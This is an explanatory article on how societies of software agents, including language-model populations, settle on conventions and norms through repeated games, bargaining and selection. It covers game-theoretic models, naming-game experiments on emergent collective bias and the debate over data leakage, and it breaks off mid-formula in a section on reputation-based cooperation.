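# How societies of software agents can arrive at shared codes of conduct through repeated games, bargaining and selection

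## What is a code of conduct among software agents, and when has it emerged?

A code of conduct is a society's set of norms for all the situations in which its members interact. The members of a society of software agents are programs that choose their own actions, such as the controllers of self-driving cars, trading programs, and language models that carry out tasks for their users. These programs compete for road space, bandwidth and customers, but they can often do better by cooperating, so it matters whether they share rules about who gives way and what happens to those that cheat. Engineers can write those rules in advance, but agents that meet repeatedly may also settle on rules that nobody wrote. Research on how this happens draws on game theory, evolutionary biology and the philosophy of convention as much as on computer science.

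### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each agent's payoff, a number measuring how well it does, depends on its own action and the actions of others. For example, two programs, A and B, might each hold a file that the other needs. Each can cooperate by using bandwidth to send its file, or defect by not sending it and saving the bandwidth. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

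| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting in either case, and so does B, so they earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.

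A coordination game poses a different problem. Two robots approach each other in a corridor, and each keeps to its left or its right.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **A keeps right** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria in which both robots make a definite choice, both left and both right, and they are equally good. Neither robot has any motive to cheat, but they have no way of knowing which of the two to play.

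A repeated game is the same game played many times, so that agents can react to what happened before. Suppose agent A plays the Prisoner's Dilemma using tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. Against another tit-for-tat agent, A earns 3 a round, or 30 over ten rounds. An agent that always defects against tit for tat earns 5 once and then 1 nine times, for a total of 14. When the agents expect enough further rounds and do not know which will be the last, tit for tat on both sides is an equilibrium, so repetition can sustain conduct that a single meeting cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds a condition on the payoffs that matters only under repetition, which is that two agents who take turns exploiting each other must average less than two who always cooperate. Here they average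 2.5, compared with 3 for steady cooperators.

### Conventions, norms, designed rules and codes

A convention is a shared regularity that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the standard analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Each also prefers general conformity provided that nearly all the others conform, and some alternative regularity would have served in the same way. All this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is a convention under this definition, but eating is not, because people would eat even if others didn't.

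A norm is a shared rule about what to do in a kind of situation, usually backed by sanctions or disapproval. (A sanction is a cost that one agent imposes on another for breaking a rule, and a metanorm is a rule that requires punishing those who fail to punish.) Norms differ from conventions mostly in that agents are tempted to break them. A robot does best by keeping right if it expects the others to, whereas a program that expects its partner to send the file does best, in that round, by sending nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), following a norm is almost never in the individual's immediate interest. The entry relies heavily on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that people follow a norm when they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. For people who hold those beliefs and wish to conform,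 the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, universal cooperation and universal defection.

Philosophers disagree about how sharply conventions differ from norms. Margaret Gilbert objected to Lewis that a real convention implies that people ought to follow it, which his definition leaves out. Lewis had argued that conventions tend to become norms anyway, since someone who breaks one acts against everybody's preferences, including their own, and attracts reproach. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could keep up a Lewisian convention without ever disapproving of anyone. This is a thought experiment for people but the ordinary case for simple learning programs, which can keep to the right indefinitely and have no attitude to a robot that keeps to the left. Much of the modelling literature still calls the result a norm. Morales,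 Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) say in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* that evolutionary modellers usually count a norm as established once a majority of agents has adopted a strategy that each prefers to keep while the others keep it.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed that the designers of a robot society should fix some "social laws" ahead of time, for instance that every robot keeps to the right of the path. Each programmer then gives up some freedom and can rely on the other robots in return. If the robots found the convention of keeping right for themselves, its content would be the same. It would differ from the designed rule only in its history and in whether anyone has to enforce it.

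Agents seldom play only one game. Morales and colleagues point out that drivers need one rule for entering a junction and another for overtaking, and they call the whole set of rules a normative system. Other writers prefer "constitution". In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), a constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language, each with a name, some guidance and a priority level. When several rules apply to an agent, it follows the one with the highest priority, because rules in the same code can conflict. Both terms mean what "code of conduct" means here, though a code need not be written down. It may exist only as a pattern in what the agents do across their ensemble of games, the set of different games that members of one society play.

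### What "emergent" requires

A rule is emergent if nobody supplied its content in advance and the agents' own interaction explains why that rule took hold rather than another.

*On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives the most exact version of the first claim. Its example is a group of manufacturing robots that must assemble new parts using either of two attachment widgets, both of which came on the market after the robots were built. Either widget works, but joining parts fitted with different widgets carries a high conversion cost. The designer could have given the robots a general instruction, such as "choose according to how often you have tried each option and the payoff from each", but could not have named a widget. The paper formalizes this as obliviousness, which means that the agents' learning rule may not refer to the names of actions or the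 identities of agents. If someone swaps the labels of the two widgets throughout a robot's history, the robot's choice must swap too. If agents following such a rule still converge on one widget, the designer cannot have built in that choice.

They add a second requirement, locality, under which an agent may use only its own history, not statistics about the whole population. Emergence does not require locality, and many economic models do without it. But locality makes the second claim easier to believe, because no central source of information could have steered the result.

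Obliviousness is hard to achieve with language models. Their training text is full of human rules, so a group that settles on keeping right may be reproducing a rule from that text instead of arriving at it through interaction. Giving the actions invented names helps somewhat. The traffic simulation of Morales and colleagues is a mixed case, because a central system writes the candidate rules but the cars' encounters determine which one wins. When the system detects that cars are in danger of colliding, it writes the candidates for that situation: no restriction, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. It assigns them to different cars and then increases the share of the rules that do well.

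### Three routes to a code

In repeated play, each agent adjusts its conduct to what it has experienced, and the adjustments of many agents converge without anyone proposing a rule. The robots with their widgets reach shared conduct this way, as do two programs that each learn to refuse after the other has refused.

In bargaining, agents dispute the rule itself. Suppose two programs have to use the same data format, and each prefers its own. If they match, the one whose format they use gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they fail to match, both get 0, which is the disagreement point, or what each party gets if bargaining fails. They could use threats and promises to settle the dispute each time it arises. In 1959, the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley suggested, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in its entry on norms, that parties in this position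 save themselves trouble by agreeing on a rule beforehand, such as taking turns. Taking turns would give each program 1.5 on average. Bargaining can also be implicit, with each agent holding out for its preferred arrangement until one gives way, and it is then hard to distinguish from repeated play.

Selection requires several rules to be present at once. Those that do better become more common, even if the agents don't understand why or know what game they are playing.

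### How selection works: the Hawk-Dove game

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the standard example in 1973. Two animals, or two programs, compete for a resource of value $V$. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by $C$. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. Each entry is the payoff to the agent on the left.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
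|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| **Dove** | 0 | $V/2$ |

Let $V=4$ and $C=10$, so that the four payoffs are −3, 4, 0 and 2. Let $h$ be the share of Hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. The fitness of a strategy is its average payoff, which gives

$$W_H = h\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-h)\,V, \qquad W_D = (1-h)\,\frac{V}{2}.$$

Under the replicator dynamics a strategy grows when it earns more than the population average $\bar W$ and shrinks when it earns less. In the form that Morales and colleagues use, the next generation's share of Hawks is

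$$h' = h + h\,(W_H - \bar W).$$

When 10% of the agents are Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Dove. Hawks earn 3.3 and Doves earn 1.8, so the Hawks' share rises to 23.5%. One generation later it is about 38%, and then it settles at 40%. This happens because the difference in fitness, $W_H - W_D = (V-hC)/2$, is positive while the Hawks' share $h$ is below $V/C$ and negative above it. Biologists read the formula as reproduction, but for software agents the natural reading is imitation, with agents tending to copy whoever appears to be doing well.

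A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone uses it. Write $\pi(x \mid y)$ for the payoff of $x$ against $y$. Maynard Smith's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that $\sigma$ is evolutionarily stable if for every other strategy $\mu$ either

$$\pi(\sigma \mid \sigma) > \pi(\mu \mid \sigma),$$

or the two are equal and

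$$\pi(\sigma \mid \mu) > \pi(\mu \mid \mu).$$

In words, the newcomer either does worse against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself, or does equally well against it but does worse against other newcomers than the established strategy does. With the numbers above, neither pure strategy meets either condition. A lone Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the Doves earn 2 from each other, and a lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −3 from each other. Playing Hawk with probability 40% meets the second condition.

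That is a poor outcome for everyone, because the agents still fight in 16% of their meetings and average only 1.2. They can do better if they can tell their roles apart, and the agent that already holds the resource plays Hawk while the newcomer plays Dove. Neither gains by deviating, because the newcomer would get −3 instead of 0 and the holder 2 instead of 4. Nobody fights, and an agent that is equally often holder and newcomer averages 2. The economist Robert Sugden calls this a convention of property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it falls outside Lewis's definition, since someone playing Hawk would rather that everyone else played Dove. With the payoffs in this table, neither agent would gain by deviating from the opposite rule either, under which the holder always yields.

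Evolutionary stability protects a rule only against rare newcomers, and a large enough group of them may still take over. For populations with a low, steady rate of random errors, theorists use another concept, stochastic stability, which identifies the state such a population occupies almost all the time. Stability also doesn't imply that a rule is good for those who follow it. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the evolutionarily stable strategy is to defect.

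### Three processes under one name

Papers on agent societies use "selection" and "evolution" for three processes that can favour opposite rules.

The Hawk-Dove calculation describes agents that copy whoever earns most within their population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this kind of imitation destroys cooperation. When half the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 1.5 on average and a defector earns 3, and defectors also earn more at any other mixture.

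Competition between groups, by contrast, favours cooperation. Each member of a society of cooperators earns 3, while each member of a society of defectors earns 1. If poor societies collapse or lose their members to rich ones, cooperation can spread even though defectors do better inside every mixed society. The outcome depends on how fast groups replace one another compared with how fast agents copy their neighbours, so a report that "cooperative norms evolved" in a model is incomplete without those two rates.

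The remaining process is search by an outside optimiser. Kumar and colleagues let a language model propose changes to a written constitution, run six agents under each version in a small simulated world, and keep the versions that score best on a measure combining productivity, survival and absence of conflict. The agents do not copy one another, and their societies do not compete. The experimenters set the measure, so the winning constitution may not benefit any agent that follows it. Nobody supplied its content in advance, which meets half of the requirement for emergence, but the search selects the rules rather than the agents doing so. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) distinguishes rules that agents arrive at by governing themselves from rules that an optimiser discovers for them.

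### From Lewis to artificial societies

The idea that order can arise without an agreement goes back at least to David Hume, who gave the example of two men rowing a boat in time without having promised each other anything. Lewis gave the idea a mathematical form, building on Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Language was one of his motives. People could hardly have used words to agree on the first words, so if language rests on convention, conventions must be able to form without an agreement.

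The political scientist Robert Axelrod took up the harder case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Around 1980 he invited researchers to submit programs to two computer tournaments of the repeated game, and tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won both. He also ran simulations in which strategies spread in proportion to their scores. These were literally societies of software agents, but people had written every strategy, so the simulations could show only which ones prevailed.

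Shoham and Tennenholtz came to the subject from robotics and began by designing social laws. They wanted a middle ground between having a single programmer control every robot and having the robots negotiate at every near-collision, both of which they found unattractive. The choice of law matters a great deal. Their simplest traffic law sends all robots along one fixed loop through every cell of a grid. It prevents every collision, but a robot may have to travel through the whole grid to reach a neighbouring cell. A more elaborate law, for robots that can detect their neighbours, also prevents collisions and allows nearly direct routes. They also proved that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method for it is known.

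Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out another weakness of design. The theory assumes that agents obey, but when different designers build the agents, some laws may be irrational to follow. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) had already turned to conventions that arise in play, because designers may not know what a society will be like, or it may change after they finish. They proved that agents with a simple learning rule, and no information beyond their own experience, will eventually reach a convention in a class of games that includes the coordination game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their definition of a convention is broader than Lewis's, since it requires only that all agents restrict themselves to the same action. Universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore counts, even though any agent could gain in the next round by defecting.

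## How does repeated play produce a shared convention?

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that agents with a simple learning rule eventually reach a convention, but such a proof doesn't show which convention they reach or how long they take. Both questions are easiest to study in coordination games, because no agent gains by cheating. Suppose software agents meet in pairs and each has to use one of two message formats. Format A is faster, but either works if both agents use it.

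| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Either format can become the convention, even though A is better. Once everyone else uses B, an agent earns 2 by using B and nothing by using A, so no agent has a reason to switch alone.

### Adaptive play

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how a population can settle on a convention in such a game with very little reasoning. In his model, called adaptive play, agents from a large population meet at random and play the game once. Before choosing, each agent looks at a random sample of $k$ of the last $m$ plays. It assumes that its partner will behave like the agents in the sample and chooses the best reply, the action with the highest expected payoff. The new play then enters the record and the oldest one drops out. The agents need none of the common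 knowledge that Lewis's definition of a convention requires.

Let each agent sample 7 of the last 20 plays. If a share $p$ of its sample used A, it expects $3p$ from using A and $2(1-p)$ from using B. A is better when

$$3p > 2(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{5}.$$

An agent therefore plays A if at least three of the seven plays it samples are A. This adds another A to the record and makes the next agent more likely to find three as well. Once all 20 recorded plays are the same, every sample contains only that action, and without errors no agent switches to another. Young defines a convention as such a state. His later survey, *The Economics of Convention* (1996), describes conventions as the accumulation of many precedents and gives the side of the road on which Europeans drive as one example.

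Each agent must sample only part of the record, because agents who read all of it can fail to coordinate forever. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) describes a game in which one of two agents must give way. If exactly one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets $\sqrt{2}$. Otherwise both get 0. If both agents read the entire record, and it contains only plays in which both yielded or both refused, they choose the same reply and fail again, and this repeats in every later play. Because $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, no finite record leaves an agent exactly indifferent, so a tie never breaks the deadlock. If each agent draws its own partial sample, the two will sometimes see different precedents and choose differently, and a few lucky draws in a row establish a convention. Young proved that with sufficiently partial samples and no errors, adaptive play reaches a convention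 from any starting record, provided that the game cannot trap agents in an endless cycle of best replies.

### Errors and stochastic stability

If agents never make errors, which convention they adopt depends on the history of play. If the early plays happen to favour B, the agents can settle on B for good, although everyone would earn more under A. Young then let agents occasionally choose an action by mistake. This makes no convention permanent, because enough mistakes close together can tip the population from one to the other. How likely each switch is depends on how many mistakes it takes.

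A population that uses B can switch to A only after three agents play A by mistake while the record still holds all three plays. Later agents who happen to sample all three reply with A, and the population can then complete the switch without further mistakes. Leaving A takes five mistakes, because an agent whose sample of seven holds four B's and three A's still expects more from A (3 × 3 = 9 against 4 × 2 = 8). If each agent errs with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of leaving B is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^3$ and the chance of leaving A to $\varepsilon^5$. Cutting $\varepsilon$ to a tenth therefore makes exits from B about a thousand times rarer and exits from A about a hundred thousand times rarer. As errors become very rare, the population spends almost all its time at A, wherever it began, so A is stochastically stable and B is not.

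A wins here because it is the better choice for an agent that is unsure what its partner will do. A also has the higher payoff, but in other games, such as Bokrantz's example of the Stag Hunt, the better choice under uncertainty can have the lower payoff.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting stag together gives the highest payoff, but hunting hare gives at least 2 whatever the partner does. Stag is the best reply only if more than two thirds of an agent's sample hunted stag. With samples of seven, it takes five mistakes to move the population from hare to stag but only three to move it back, so the population hunts hare almost all the time and gets half the payoff it could.

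Game theorists call Hare the risk-dominant equilibrium because it has the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone. At Stag each agent would lose 1, for a product of 1, and at Hare each would lose 2, for a product of 4. (In the format game the products are 9 for A and 4 for B.) Young proved that in a game with two agents, two actions each and two strict equilibria, only a risk-dominant equilibrium can be stochastically stable. Rare errors therefore select the convention that is hardest to upset, which may be the worse one for everybody.

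This result doesn't extend to larger games in general, although Young's method of counting errors does, and he also applied it to bargaining. The result also depends on how agents sample past play. In a 1995 variant by Hurkens, an agent can draw the same past play several times, so a single mistake may fill its whole sample. Leaving Stag then takes as few mistakes as leaving Hare, and both conventions keep recurring in the long run.

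### Why neighbours change the speed

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that how quickly a population reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium depends on who meets whom. In a large population where anyone may meet anyone, this can take so long that history largely determines what agents do over any realistic period. When agents interact with only a few neighbours, risk dominance may determine the outcome instead.

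The format game shows why. Suppose 1,000 agents all use B, each errs 1% of the time, and each replies to the whole population. About 400 of them would have to err at once before A became the best reply. On average 10 do, so in practice the population will never leave B.

Suppose the same agents are arranged in a ring, and each deals only with its two neighbours. An agent with one neighbour on A and one on B does better with A, which yields 3 half the time, than with B, which yields 2 half the time. So if two adjacent agents in a ring of B's switch to A by mistake in the same round, both will stay with A, and the agents on either side of them will switch in the next round. The patch of A's grows by two agents a round and covers the ring in about 500 rounds. Each adjacent pair errs together once in 10,000 rounds, so with 1,000 pairs a patch starts about every ten rounds. A pair that errs towards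 B in a ring of A's goes straight back to A.

### The naming game with language models

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language models form conventions in this way. It used the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to pick the same name from a list. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Claude-3.5-Sonnet. At each step, two random agents each picked one of the same ten letters, listed in a new random order for each agent. If they matched, both gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw both players' choices and the points from its own last five meetings. The prompt described a game between two players without mentioning a population, and agents received no reward for agreement across the group.

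At first, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular, but then one letter took over. All the models except Llama 2, the oldest, had a shared convention by population round 15. (In the group's later papers, a population round is as many pairwise meetings as there are agents, which would mean about 30 meetings per agent by round 15.) Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of population rounds. Populations choosing from all 26 letters reached agreement too.

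The models' choices look much like Young's best replies. When Ashery and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 only two letters, Q and M, an agent whose first meeting was a match repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and an agent whose first meeting was a mismatch switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. In both cases the agent usually chose the letter its partner had just used, which is the best reply to a sample of one.

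In a separate study, *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found the same with longer histories. They ran the game with Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared two explanations of its choices. Under fictitious play, an agent responds to how often the partners it remembers used each letter. Under reinforcement learning, it repeats whichever letter has brought it the best rewards. Fictitious play fitted Gemini's choices better at every memory length they tried. Given 240 of the same histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Gemini's choice 95.4% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 94.2% of the time.

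### A bias that single agents do not show

Young's theory treats equally good actions as interchangeable, so each letter should win equally often. In the experiment, some letters won far more often than others, and the favoured letters differed between models. Individual bias explains part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, because single agents overwhelmingly choose it even with no history of play. But populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents still favoured some letters in the main experiment, even though single agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters used there.

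Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in the two-letter game. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third meeting the figure was 56.3%. The difference came from how the model treated mixed histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, and then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, an unbiased model would choose Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 chose it only 45% of the time. The model therefore violates Shoham and Tennenholtz's obliviousness condition, which covers this swap. A small bias like this gives M more successful matches, which agents then remember and repeat.

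The effect grows with the size of the group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate large populations. In groups of 24, interaction could amplify or reverse an individual preference, or create a preference where individuals had none. Populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had almost the same preference. Above a certain size, chance no longer affected the outcome, and every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

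This result is compatible with Ellison's finding that history matters most in large, well-mixed populations. Ellison asks whether a population leaves a convention it already has, whereas Flint and colleagues start with agents whose memories are empty. In both cases, individual accidents average out in a large population, so they don't overturn an established convention, and a new convention follows whatever bias the agents share.

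### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues also started populations in complete agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. Everyone else switched once there were enough committed agents. The share required ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% for Llama 2. Controlled experiments with people have put this share at about 25%. Committed agents have more influence than Young's mistaken ones because they never switch back, so their choices keep entering other agents' memories.

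It took a larger committed minority to overturn the "strong" convention (the letter that a population tended to choose from scratch) than the "weak" one. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weak convention even without committed agents. Payoffs can't explain this difference, because both letters had the same payoff and so neither was risk-dominant. The models' shared bias toward one letter seems to make that convention harder to overturn, as a higher payoff does in Young's model.

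These populations were well mixed, and results differ when agents interact only with their neighbours in a network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours and ran 432 games. Most pairs learned to match, but only a minority of groups had settled on a single letter after 400 meetings. Different neighbourhoods kept different letters, especially in clustered networks and when agents remembered more. In the less clustered networks, agents that remembered two meetings ended up matching 99.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for agents that remembered ten. A longer memory preserves more outdated evidence. Agents that linked two neighbourhoods did worst because they kept receiving conflicting answers.

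*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded choice probabilities to simulate up to 100,000 agents. With three of the four models, agents reached agreement more slowly in sparse networks, taking up to twelve times as long. The paper also measures how many committed agents, placed at random among 10,000, would overturn a convention. The table gives medians across the word pairs tested.

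| Model | Strong convention, well mixed | Strong convention, four neighbours each | Weak convention, well mixed | Weak convention, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For every model except Llama, weak conventions were much easier to overturn when agents had few neighbours, as Ellison's argument would suggest. His argument doesn't explain why GPT-4o's and Phi-4's strong conventions also became easier to overturn, since in the ring a patch of the weaker format dies out at once. This may be because committed agents cannot die out. Their position matters even more than their number. In a network where a few agents had very many connections, the median minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% when committed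 agents occupied those hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least connected places. A designer who estimates a convention's stability from a well-mixed test could therefore be badly wrong.

### Is it emergence or data leakage?

Language models are trained on a large amount of text about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that Ashery's agents may simply be reproducing that literature. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what to do after a success, and how play would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted the global outcome. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code limits an agent's options to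 the last name that matched, so it is trivial that the agent uses that name again.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that pruning is a standard part of the naming game and explains agreement only within a pair. If every pair kept its first successful name, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree. They also asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population. The models always answered one opponent, so they were apparently not drawing on what they had read about populations. The reply also points out that an agent reciting "converge and then stay" would not give in to a committed minority.

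The argument about pairs is good, and later work further weakens the pruning objection. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents always chose from all ten letters and saw an unedited record of recent meetings. The number of letters in use still fell quickly, although often not to one. The argument from committed minorities is weaker, because a model that had learned from its training text to copy recent partners would also adopt a minority's choice.

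The models' habit of matching recent partners probably comes from text about people or games, and nothing in these experiments rules that out. Barrie and Törnberg note that something similar happens with people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. But the simulations are strong evidence that the population's agreement is not itself recited from such text. The simulated agents are tables of probabilities that respond to five remembered meetings. Populations of these tables usually converge, even though a table cannot recognise a game or foresee this outcome.

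Passaro and colleagues ran the most telling comparison, though they designed it for another purpose. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement in well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more. With four fixed neighbours each, they agreed in every run, but when the simulation reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, they never agreed. The agents' way of responding and Llama's training data were the same in all three conditions, and only the pattern of meetings differed.

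Another test is to rerun a population from the same start. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, count a regularity as a norm only if similar groups can settle on different ones. The original naming game passes weakly, because different runs end on different letters but some letters win much more often. The large populations of Flint and colleagues fail, because the same word wins every time. Training can leak preferences as well as research findings. In those populations it determines which word wins, through a shared bias that appears only when agents interact.

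Barrie and Törnberg would be persuaded by a game that could not have appeared in any model's training data, or by strict control over that data. They think disguising the familiar game with odd symbols would not be enough, because a model could still recognise its structure. None of the follow-up experiments has met this standard, because they all kept the naming game.

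## What makes agents keep a rule that costs them something?

Unlike a convention, a rule of mutual help in the file-sharing game gives agents a reason to break it, so the rule can last only if agents who break it lose more later than they gain now.

### The threat to stop cooperating

Suppose two programs both use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects forever. In this example, an agent gets the temptation payoff $T = 5$ for defecting against a cooperator, the reward $R = 3$ for mutual cooperation, $P = 1$ for mutual defection and $S = 0$ for cooperating with a defector. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. It can represent the agent's patience or the probability that there will be a next round.

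An agent that keeps cooperating earns

$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

An agent that defects earns $T$ once and $P$ in every later round, for a total of $T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$R \ge (1-\delta)\,T + \delta P, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. With $\delta = 0.4$, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. If $\delta$ is the chance of meeting again, the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an average of two meetings. Cooperation also requires that the agents not know which meeting will be the last. In a known final round, neither has anything to lose by defecting, so both will defect there whatever happened before. The threat of defection in that round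 therefore can't deter defection in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Grim trigger is also fragile when agents make mistakes. If each agent defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, two agents have only about a 13% chance of still cooperating after 100 rounds. A milder strategy returns to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection. The defector gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in each of those rounds, so this deters defection only if $\delta + \delta^2 \ge 1$, or $\delta$ is at least about 0.62. Agents therefore need to care more about the future under this strategy than under grim trigger.

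### The folk theorem and its awkward consequence

The same reasoning supports many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Each agent has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest that others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the file-sharing game this is 1, since an agent can always defect. According to the folk theorem, if the agents are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce can be reached in an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each agent gets more than its minimum.

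One such equilibrium is a code under which B always sends its file while A sends its own only every other round. A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. B would then get only 1 per round, so it does better to comply when the discount factor $\delta$ is above about 0.84. Permanent defection by both is also an equilibrium, for any value of $\delta$.

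Repetition therefore explains how agents can keep a rule that requires sacrifice, but not which rule they keep or whether the rule is good. Axelrod gives a human example in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In 1804 Alexander Hamilton wrote down five reasons for refusing a duel with Aaron Burr, but he accepted because he expected to lose his public influence if he refused, and the duel killed him. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson state the general point in the title of their 1992 paper, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

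### Reputation

Grim trigger works only when the same two agents keep meeting. In a large society they may never meet again, but third parties can react instead if they know what happened. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

The usual model is a donation game. A donor can give up a payoff $c$ so that a recipient gains a larger payoff $b$, and partners change every round. Everyone has a public reputation, good or bad. A social norm in this literature consists of an action rule, which specifies whom a donor should help, and an assessment rule, which determines the donor's new reputation.

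The obvious assessment rule, image scoring, counts helping as good and refusing as bad. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) includes a calculation that makes the rule's flaw easy to see. Suppose donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones. An agent keeps its reputation until it next acts as donor, and if it is equally likely to be donor or recipient, it will be a recipient once on average before then. A good reputation is therefore worth exactly $b$. Under image scoring, a donor who refuses a bad recipient saves $c$ but loses a good reputation worth $b$. Since $b$ exceeds $c$, the donor does better to help, and a bad reputation then carries no penalty.

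The assessment rule has to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked all 4,096 combinations of rules that use only the action and the two parties' reputations. They found eight, now known as the "leading eight", that keep a high level of cooperation stable. The table shows what the eight have in common.

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
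|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The three assessments that vary can each be good or bad, which gives eight rules. These assessments also determine whether a bad donor helps a bad recipient. A good donor may refuse to help a bad recipient without penalty, and a bad donor can regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient. Stern judging, one of the eight, also assigns a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient.

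When errors are very rare, all eight are stable whenever $b > c$. Errors raise the bar. For stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues derive the condition

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)(1-\mu_e)(1-2\mu)},$$

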